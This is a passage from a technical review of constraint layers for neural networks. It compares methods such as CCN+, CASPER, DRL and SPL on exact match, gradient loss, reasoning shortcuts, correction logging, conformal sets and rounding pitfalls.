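| 3 | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| 4 | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 | 4.0% | 0% |

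The standard errors are about 0.5 to 0.6 points for the solver and 0.8 to 1.4 for the other two methods. The study normally uses 25 training runs, five on each of five datasets. For this comparison, however, the appendix describes three training runs for each of three network sizes, and the results are for each method's best size.

The solver couldn't have lowered exact match, because it only repairs the plain network's forbidden outputs. Roughly a third to two fifths of the outputs it repaired became completely correct. The sequential model gained more because it can also correct outputs that are permitted but wrong.

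CCN+'s label-by-label corrections could explain a smaller gain than the solver's, but not a worse result than the plain network's, because adding CCN+ to an already trained network couldn't have reduced exact match. If the 1.6-point drop isn't noise, it must come from training with the layer in place. The loss function is a possible cause. The settings list ordinary cross-entropy and don't mention the loss designed for CCN+. With C-HMCNN, the adapted loss accounted for the entire gain in the revised experiments.

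#### More training data

The researchers also varied the number of training examples, keeping two clauses per label and the same 4,000 test examples. The table again shows changes in exact match in percentage points.

| Training examples | CCN+ | Solver | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +0.8 | +5.3 | +8.4 |
| 400 | 0.0 | +6.1 | +9.4 |
| 4,000 | −0.6 | +2.9 | +6.1 |
| 8,000 | −0.9 | +2.4 | +4.8 |
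| 16,000 | −1.3 | +1.7 | +3.9 |

The gains shrink beyond 400 examples. A network trained on more data probably breaks the rules less often, so the solver has fewer outputs to repair. With only 80 examples, the network may break the rules more often, but its raw outputs are also less accurate, so the nearest permitted output is less likely to be correct.

#### Numbers instead of labels

In another test, the outputs were ten numbers subject to either-or rules about the intervals they could lie in. Repairing the outputs with a solver lowered the average absolute error by 2.6% with one clause per variable and by 5.0% with four. DRL raised the error by 38% with two clauses per variable, and its compilation timed out with three or more. DRL may again have done worse because it corrects one value at a time.

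#### How far the results apply

The comparison may favour the solver, which repairs predictions with the same nearest-output operation that the generator used to create many of the correct answers. The variable orderings may also have put the two layers at a disadvantage. For CCN+, the researchers started with the labels that appeared in the most clauses rather than those the network predicted best, and for DRL they used the default order.

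The sequential model's low violation rate may not carry over to larger problems. With two clauses per label, 3,000 generated examples contained only about 75 different outputs, and with four they contained about 15. A model could do well by remembering the common outputs. That is much harder on ROAD-R, where the rules permit almost five million combinations. The sequential model also doesn't guarantee compliance, so Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding solver repair, which would do so without lowering exact match.

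The study used random rules, which usually have less structure than the rules people write. It didn't test SPL or soft penalties. The researchers kept most training settings fixed, so the differences between methods are more informative than the absolute scores.

### Training with the layer or adding it afterwards

Konathala and colleagues tested this choice by using CASPER at different stages of the Warcraft path task. The table gives percentages of test maps, averaged over five runs. The penalty is an extra training term based on the size of the layer's correction.

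| Where the layer was used | 12 × 12: optimal | 12 × 12: valid | 30 × 30: optimal | 30 × 30: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59.7 | 62.5 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Training only | 57.8 | 60.5 | 5.7 | 9.4 |
| Prediction only | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 | 100 |
| Both, without the penalty | 77.5 | 100 | 11.0 | 100 |
| Both, with the penalty | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 | 100 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from using the layer at prediction time. Also using it during training added 0.4 points on the small maps and 0.6 on the large ones, which is within the variation between runs. When the researchers removed the layer after training, the network did about as well as one that had never used it, so it hadn't learned to follow the rules on its own.

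Wang, He and colleagues (2023) also show theoretically, in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, that correcting a model's violations at prediction time lowers its expected error. A soft penalty in training excludes models that contradict the rules, which narrows the gap between performance on training data and on new data. But the penalty can also favour a less accurate model because its violations are smaller. Wang and colleagues give conditions under which correction at prediction time makes up for this bias. Daniele, van Krieken and colleagues (2022), in *Refining neural network predictions using background knowledge*, cite an earlier experiment in which adding such a correction improved on a penalty alone.

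Training with the layer probably matters more when there are no correct answers to learn from. In *Πnet*, Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025) train networks to solve optimisation problems by minimising the objective directly, with a layer that projects each output onto a convex set. Without limits, such a problem may have no solution. For example, a network rewarded for profit might keep raising production indefinitely. Adding a limit after training would bring production down to a possible level, but the network would not have learned how to divide limited capacity between products.

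Two earlier results fit this explanation. In the CAffNet experiments, the simulated robot got stuck beside an obstacle when it received the correction only after training. For synthetic patient records and similar data, most of the gain in usefulness came from training with the linear layer. In both cases, the network had no single correct output to copy for each input.

### Lost gradients and how to restore them

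Training through a projection can stop a network from learning to produce better values. If a layer lowers every value above 3 to exactly 3, raw outputs of 4 and 5 both become 3. Small changes to a raw output above 3 then have no effect on the loss, so the gradient is zero.

CASPER loses only part of the gradient. In the earlier colour example, the network's probabilities are (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), the rule requires yellow, the first colour, and the layer returns (0.405, 0.395, 0.2). The first two corrected values depend only on the sum of the first two raw values. If the network raised yellow to 0.35 and lowered the second colour to 0.45, the corrected output would stay the same. Training therefore gives the network no signal to favour yellow over the second colour, which is what it needs to learn.

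Suppose yellow is correct and the loss is −ln(0.405). The gradient with respect to the corrected probabilities is about (−2.47, 0, 0). Backpropagating through the layer replaces the first two values with their average, giving (−1.23, −1.23, 0). Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes yellow and the second colour up equally.

Konathala and colleagues prove that the gradient loses one independent direction for each competing value that the layer has to adjust. When the network's top choice is already permitted, the whole gradient passes through.

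The penalty on the size of the correction restores the missing directions. It adds

(λ/2) · ‖corrected − raw‖²

to the loss, where λ sets its strength. The gradient of this term is λ times the raw probabilities minus the corrected ones. With λ = 1, as in the Warcraft experiments, that is (−0.105, 0.105, 0), which pushes yellow up and the second colour down. The total gradient becomes about (−1.34, −1.13, 0), so training now raises yellow more than its rival. In the ablation, the penalty added 1.2 points on the small maps and 1.1 on the large ones. The second difference is within the variation between runs.

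Schneider and Kuhn avoid this loss of gradients by changing the layer instead. Their Soft-Radial Projection never gives two different raw outputs the same result, so it keeps some gradient in every direction, although the gradient shrinks as the raw output moves far outside the permitted set. They attribute nearest-point projection's poor result in the ride-sharing test to lost gradients.

However, RAYEN also maps many raw outputs to the same point, and it served as much demand as Soft-Radial Projection. One possible reason is that RAYEN loses only the direction along its ray, while nearest-point projection loses a direction for every independent limit that the corrected output reaches. With 150 zones, there can be many such limits.

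### Why the layers' designers report larger gains

The C-HMCNN, CCN+, SPL and DRL papers all report that their layers improved results, often with much larger gains than CCN+ achieved on the artificial tasks. A large part of the difference comes from how often the plain network breaks the rules. On the artificial tasks in the first table, it broke them at most 10.5% of the time. On the small Warcraft maps, 37.5% of its paths were invalid, and CCN+ raised the share of optimal paths from 59.7% to 74.2%.

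But a high violation rate makes improvement possible without guaranteeing it. On the large maps, almost 94% of the plain network's paths were invalid, yet adding CASPER at prediction time raised the share of optimal paths by only 6.4 percentage points. The network's predictions were too far from the best route for the layer to recover it.

The amount of data matters for the same reason. Most of the C-HMCNN datasets had at most 7,000 training examples, and DRL's largest gains came from a dataset with 835 samples. But more data reduces a layer's benefit only if the network learns the rules from it. The Warcraft networks trained on 10,000 maps and still produced many broken paths.

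Network size may matter too. In a separate test, Buleshnyi and colleagues gave the networks only the answer to a logical question about the labels, not the labels themselves. DeepProbLog, which reasons with the rules, beat a plain network when the networks were small, but the difference largely disappeared with deeper ones.

The choice of measure can even reverse the result. These percentages are for the small Warcraft maps:

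| Method | Valid path | Whole path matches | Individual connections correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.5 | 58.5 | 98.3 |
| CCN+ | 100 | 68.6 | 97.5 |
| CASPER | 100 | 73.9 | 98.1 |

Both layers made many more paths completely correct but slightly lowered the share of correct connections. SPL showed the same pattern on Warcraft maps. Whole-path accuracy is the better measure for someone who needs a usable route, but the accuracy of individual labels may matter more in a medical archive, where each label helps doctors find images.

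Stoian and Giunchiglia evaluated DRL by testing whether synthetic records were useful for training classifiers. A generator has no single correct record to match, so moving a value to the edge of a permitted interval may do little harm. In the other evaluation, which used the artificial tasks, every input had one correct output, and any move away from it counted as an error.

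## What can still go wrong when every output meets the requirement?

Most requirements describe how the parts of an output relate to each other. They don't compare the output with the world, so a false output can meet all of them. For example, the ROAD-R rules apply to the labels of each box, so if a detector draws no box around a pedestrian crossing the road, the layer can't correct the error.

### Permitted but false outputs

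A box doesn't prevent such errors either. The ROAD-R rules permit almost five million label combinations, and only one is correct for a given box.

Networks can also satisfy an "if … then" rule by never predicting the "if" part. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show this with handwritten digits in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the labels from the training images of sixes and supplied a rule instead: if an image looks like a nine when turned upside down, it is a six. With an existing soft penalty, the network learned not to recognise the upside-down images as nines, so the rule never applied. Their own penalty, which also learns which part of the rule each example should satisfy, gave 98.8% accuracy, comparable to training with all the labels. A constraint layer would not have prevented the shortcut, because the rule permits predictions without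 the "if" part.

One remedy is to add evidence from outside the network. For example, a rule could require a box wherever the car's radar detects an object within 20 metres. Missing a pedestrian whom the radar detected within that range would then violate the requirement. Without such evidence, the designer has to measure missed pedestrians directly, because the violation rate is zero however many the detector misses.

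### When the formula differs from the intention

A layer enforces the formula that someone wrote, which may not match the requirement they had in mind. For example, the rules that Konathala and colleagues gave CASPER for Warcraft paths also permit routes that revisit a square, so a program removes the loops before scoring, turning the route A, B, C, B, D into A, B, D.

This repair is safe because every remaining move was already legal, the route still ends at the goal, and its total can only fall, since every tile adds a positive amount. The researchers applied it to all the methods they compared. But the layer guarantees a path without loops only when it is used with the loop-cutting program.

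A formula can also be too strict, as when SPL's limit on path length excluded some valid routes. Class hierarchies can be too loose or too strict. If a catalogue of animals omits the link from "bat" to "mammal", the layer can label an image "bat" but not "mammal". Wrongly listing bats as birds does more damage. When the network correctly gives "bat" a score of 0.9, the maximum layer raises "bird" to at least 0.9, so better recognition of bats produces more false "bird" labels.

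As described earlier, repairing only forbidden outputs can't lower exact match unless a rule forbids some correct labels. Suppose a rule forbids green and amber together, but 2% of the traffic lights in some country show both. A network that would have labelled 90% of those lights correctly gets all of them wrong once the rule is enforced, which lowers exact match by 1.8 percentage points.

Solvers can find some of these faults. Buleshnyi and colleagues use one to check that every input has a permitted output, which detects contradictions but misses wrong rules that are consistent with each other. A designer can also use a solver to generate examples of permitted outputs and show them to someone who knows the field. That person would see that a clause is missing if an output had Red but no TrafficLight.

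Annotated data can reveal rules that are too strict. If a human annotation breaks a rule, either the annotation or the rule is wrong, and a person has to decide which. Dropping the rule every time, as the ROAD-R team did, loses some valid rules.

### When labels don't mean what their names suggest

A rule about pedestrians protects them only if the network's "pedestrian" label refers to pedestrians. The label can end up referring to something else when a network learns intermediate labels, called concepts, from training data that don't include their correct values.

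Suppose a driving system uses a neural network to predict two concepts from a camera image, pedestrian and red light. A fixed reasoning step then outputs "stop" if either is present and "go" otherwise. The training data label each image with the correct decision but not with the concepts. A network that labels every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian still leads to the correct decision every time.

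*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview by Marconato and colleagues, calls this a reasoning shortcut: the decisions are accurate and comply with the rule, but the concepts behind them are wrong. The overview points out that shortcuts do no harm if the decisions are all that matters. They do harm when someone relies on the concepts:

- An engineer reuses the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. When a pedestrian appears, the network reports a red light, and the ambulance drives on.
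- The system explains that it stopped for a red light when the road contains only a pedestrian.
- A verification program proves that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" concept is active, but that concept detects red lights.

Correct values for the concepts during training largely prevent the problem. ROAD-R includes them for its labels, and so did CASPER's digit experiments.

#### Counting the shortcuts

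Let g be the true combination of concepts, α(g) the combination that the network predicts for it, and β(g) the decision that follows from g. The mapping α fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the data.

The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings that fit, minus one for the correct mapping.

In the driving example, one combination leads to "go" (no pedestrian and no red light) and three lead to "stop". A mapping that fits must leave the "go" combination unchanged, but it can turn each "stop" combination into any of the three. That gives 3³ = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. In general, each decision that follows from M combinations multiplies the number of mappings by Mᴹ.

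The network's design can reduce the number of shortcuts. In the earlier task with handwritten zeros and ones, the labels record only whether the two digits differ. Two digit pairs give each answer, so 2² × 2² = 16 mappings from actual to predicted pairs fit the labels, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the network has to read each digit separately, the only remaining shortcut is to swap zeros and ones. Reading separately is easy when each digit has its own image, but harder when objects share an image, as a pedestrian and a traffic light usually do.

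Missing training examples allow more wrong mappings to meet the requirement. Suppose a network learns digits only from the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding the products 20 and 6 as further labels rules out this mapping. The network could still swap 4 with 5, because neither sums nor products depend on the order of the digits, although the overview states that only the correct mapping remains. Adding the sum 5 + 5 = 10 determines how the network must read 5, and therefore 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then does the same for 3 and 2.

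Counting the mappings by hand soon becomes impractical. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a set of test tasks with a program that counts them. For the rule "all three bits are 1", the program finds six mappings that fit training data containing every combination of bits. These are the six ways of matching three names to three bits, one of which is correct. With a single training example, the count rises to 48 if the example satisfies the rule and to 336 if it doesn't.

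#### How badly trained networks misread concepts

The researchers trained two systems ten times on each of three tasks, without giving them the correct values of the concepts. DeepProbLog reasons with probabilities, and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) reason with degrees of truth. The first task was to add two digits that were either both even or both odd. The second was to decide whether two pictures of coloured shapes followed the same pattern, and the third was to choose safe actions in computer-generated road scenes. The table gives average F1-scores.

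| Task | DeepProbLog: answers | DeepProbLog: concepts | LTN: answers | LTN: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Shapes | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Road scenes | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

On the digit task, DeepProbLog almost always gave the right sum even though it almost never identified the digits correctly and used only about half of the ten digits. When the researchers replaced the traffic rules with the ambulance rules on the road scenes, the score for actions fell from 0.80 to 0.62 for DeepProbLog and from 0.82 to 0.72 for LTN. Because the researchers chose tasks that allow shortcuts, the results show how severe the problem can be but not how common it is in practice.

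#### Remedies for shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, but this takes a lot of work. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the rest wrong.

Prototypes need fewer labels than full concept labelling. In the method described in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a prototype is the average of the network's internal representations of a few labelled examples of a concept. The network assigns a new image to the concept with the nearest prototype. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) applies prototypes to shortcuts, and *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled image per digit to determine which reading is correct. According to the overview, both full concept labels and prototypes removed all shortcuts in tests with digits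 and shapes, but neither did so on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving images.

Changing the rules can also help. Suppose the designer adds a rule that red and green lights never appear together. A network that swaps pedestrians and red lights would break that rule whenever a pedestrian stands near a green light, so training would discourage the swap. This works only if the training data include such scenes.

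*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, if a network learns to read clocks only by being trained on the number of hours between two of them, it can read every clock one hour fast and still get every answer right. The overview also describes a program that designers can run before training to check whether the rules allow any shortcuts.

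An engineer can compare several networks trained on the same task. If many shortcuts exist, different networks will probably learn different ones and disagree about the concepts. Agreement doesn't prove that the concepts are right, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

### Corrections that hide a warning

A constraint layer can hide a serious failure. If an output must be at least 1, Stoian and Giunchiglia's layer, DRL, changes raw outputs of 0.9 and −500 to the same value, 1. The 0.9 may be a small error, but the −500 suggests a broken sensor or an input unlike anything in the training data.

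On the large Warcraft maps, the network trained with CASPER produced valid paths only 9.4% of the time on its own, but every corrected path was valid. Someone who saw only the corrected paths could not tell how often the network had failed.

The remedy is to record the raw output and the size of each correction. If the layer returns the permitted output nearest to the raw output, and the correct output is also permitted, then the correction is never larger than the raw error. A large correction therefore proves a large raw error, even when nobody knows the correct answer. In the earlier haemoglobin example, projection moved the raw values by 2.12, and the raw error was 4.

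This doesn't hold for layers that fix one variable at a time. In the earlier example with five columns, DRL moved the record by 1.80 in straight-line distance, although another permitted record was 1.5 away. If the closer record was correct, the correction was larger than the error. Large corrections from such layers still deserve attention, but they don't prove that the error was at least as large.

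A small correction doesn't show that an output is right, because a wrong output that already meets the requirement needs no correction. A log of corrections is most useful for detecting change. If the average correction doubles overnight, the camera may have moved or the weather may have changed.

SPL's final probabilities don't show how much probability the network originally gave to forbidden outputs, because SPL divides by Z, the total it gave to permitted ones. An input with Z = 0.9 and one with Z = 0.001 can produce exactly the same final probabilities, although in the second case the network put 99.9% of its probability on forbidden outputs. The layer already computes Z, so logging it as a warning sign adds almost no work.

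### What a corrected score means

A correction can make it misleading to read a score as a degree of confidence, as people often do. In CASPER's colour example, the requirement is that the shape is yellow, and the layer raises yellow's probability from 0.3 to 0.405. That probability should be 1 if the requirement is certainly true, and nothing in the method justifies 0.405 if the requirement might be false.

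The corrected score for yellow can even rise when its raw probability falls. If the raw probabilities are 0.03 for yellow, 0.96 for the second colour and 0.01 for the third, the layer returns 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Yellow now has a higher score than in the first case, although its raw probability is only a tenth as large.

Scores from the maximum layer can be too low. Suppose a light is red with probability 0.4 and green with probability 0.4, and it can't be both. The probability that it is a traffic light is then at least 0.8, but if the raw score for "traffic light" is below 0.4, the layer returns only 0.4. SPL's scores follow the laws of probability, but they are only as reliable as the network's own scores.

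#### Sets of answers that fit together

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a score. To build sets that miss the correct answer at most 10% of the time, a program takes three steps:

1. It collects examples that the network didn't train on, say 99 of them, and calculates one minus the probability that the network gave each correct answer.
2. It sorts these numbers and takes the 90th smallest as a cutoff. In general, with n examples and a permitted error rate of α, it takes the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
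3. For a new input, it includes every answer for which one minus the probability is no higher than the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.85, these are the answers with a probability of at least 0.15.

The guarantee holds on average over inputs if new inputs come from the same source as the 99 examples. It doesn't require the network's probabilities to be accurate, but a poor network produces larger sets.

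Separate sets for concepts and answers can contradict each other. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) presents COCOCO, a method that removes the contradictions. Suppose a system adds two digits. The set for the digits contains (7, 5) and (7, 6), and the set for the total contains 11 and 12. COCOCO removes (7, 6), because 13 isn't among the totals, and 11, because neither pair adds up to it. This leaves (7, 5) and 12. The researchers prove that one round of removals is always enough.

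If the rule is correct, this step never removes the truth when both original sets contain it. So if each set misses the truth at most 5% of the time, the consistent pair contains it at least 90% of the time. Faulty or incomplete rules weaken the guarantee. Suppose a program derives the set of answers from a concept set that contains the truth 95% of the time. If the derived set contains the right answer in only 90% of those cases, the guaranteed rate falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%.

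The method also needs some examples labeled with the correct concepts. If there are 20 concepts and the designer allows a 5% chance that at least one of their sets misses the truth, the basic version divides that 5% equally among the concepts. Each set is then allowed an error rate of only 0.25%, which requires at least 399 examples per concept and makes the sets larger. Another version of COCOCO avoids this division and lets the user limit the size of the sets.

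These examples also help users detect shortcuts. If the network confidently swaps pedestrians and red lights, it gives the correct concepts very low probabilities, so the cutoff rises and the sets include almost everything. The user can then see that the concepts are unreliable.

### Rounding, ties and programming errors

The proofs behind constraint layers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Most programming languages evaluate 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, so a record with parts of 0.1 and 0.2 and a total of 0.3 fails an exact check that the parts add up to the total. Either the check must allow a small tolerance, or the program can store values in whole units such as cents.

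The layer's theorem assumes that CASPER's margin, ε, approaches zero, but rounding also limits how small ε can be. With a margin of 0.0001, the top two scores might be 0.4 and 0.3999. The 16-bit format that many systems use to save memory rounds both to about 0.3999. The scores then tie, and the program may choose the forbidden value.

When only the final choice matters, the program can avoid this by picking the feasible value with the highest raw probability. This is the value CASPER would select, and picking it directly doesn't need a margin.

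Thresholds can also break a guarantee. For the rule "never both Red and Green", CCN+ caps Green's score at one minus Red's. If both score exactly 0.5, a program that tests for "above 0.5" predicts neither, which the rule permits, but one that tests for "at least 0.5" predicts both. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 causes a bigger problem, because Red at 0.4 and Green at 0.5 satisfy the cap but are both predicted. Unlike the maximum layer, CCN+ therefore needs a threshold of 0.5 for rules like this one.

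The code can also apply the right formula to the wrong labels. If the network's outputs are in a different order from the labels in the requirements file, the layer may enforce the traffic-light rules on pedestrians and buses. The proof still holds for the numbered outputs, but the numbers are matched to the wrong labels.

A machine-checked proof, in which a computer verifies every step, can cover the code as well as the formula. The proof has to model rounding, because a theorem about exact numbers may not hold for rounded ones. The proof can succeed even if someone wrote the wrong requirement.

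A simpler protection is an independent checker that tests the final output against the original requirements and switches to a stored permitted output if the test fails. The checker doesn't use the layer's code, so a bug in the layer can't make it accept a forbidden output. It should use the finished system's label names and number format, or it will repeat the same mistakes.

### From one component to the whole system

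Any processing after the layer can make the output violate the requirement. Suppose three numbers must add up to at most 4, and the layer returns 1.6, 1.6 and 0.8. If a display program rounds them to 2, 2 and 1, the total is 5.

Averaging permitted outputs can produce a forbidden one unless the permitted set is convex. For example, if a value must lie between 1 and 3 or between 6 and 8, then 3 and 6 are permitted but their average, 4.5, is not. A system that averages the outputs of several networks should therefore apply the layer after averaging.

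Components that each meet a requirement can also violate it when their outputs are combined. Suppose two cameras watch the same traffic light, each with its own output layer, and one outputs red while the other outputs green. Each output satisfies the rule that a light shows only one colour, but together they violate it. Only a layer or checker that receives both outputs can detect the conflict.

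The next table shows what a braking controller may assume if it receives each box's labels directly from a layer that enforces the traffic-light rules.

| Assumption | Justified? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No box has both Red and Green | Yes | The layer enforces this rule on every box |
| A box with Red also has TrafficLight | Yes | The layer enforces this rule too |
| Two boxes around the same light show the same colour | No | The layer checks each box separately |
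| A light doesn't change from red to green and back within a tenth of a second | No | This rule compares several inputs |
| A road without a pedestrian label has no pedestrian | No | The detector may have missed someone |
| A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance | No | The network may be overconfident, and the layer may have changed the score |

The first two assumptions let the programmer leave out code for impossible labels. The other four need separate evidence, such as tests of the detector or rules that cover several boxes and frames. Even a controller that reacts correctly to every correct label can hit a pedestrian the detector missed. Similarly, a shield protects a robot only if the shield's model of the environment is right.

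A later component can benefit from a layer without relying on it completely. In the Sudoku experiments, CASPER didn't guarantee a valid board, so the system still needed its later repair steps. With the original board solver, the system recovered from 94.2% of the digit reader's errors when it used CASPER and 88.2% when it used CTSketch.
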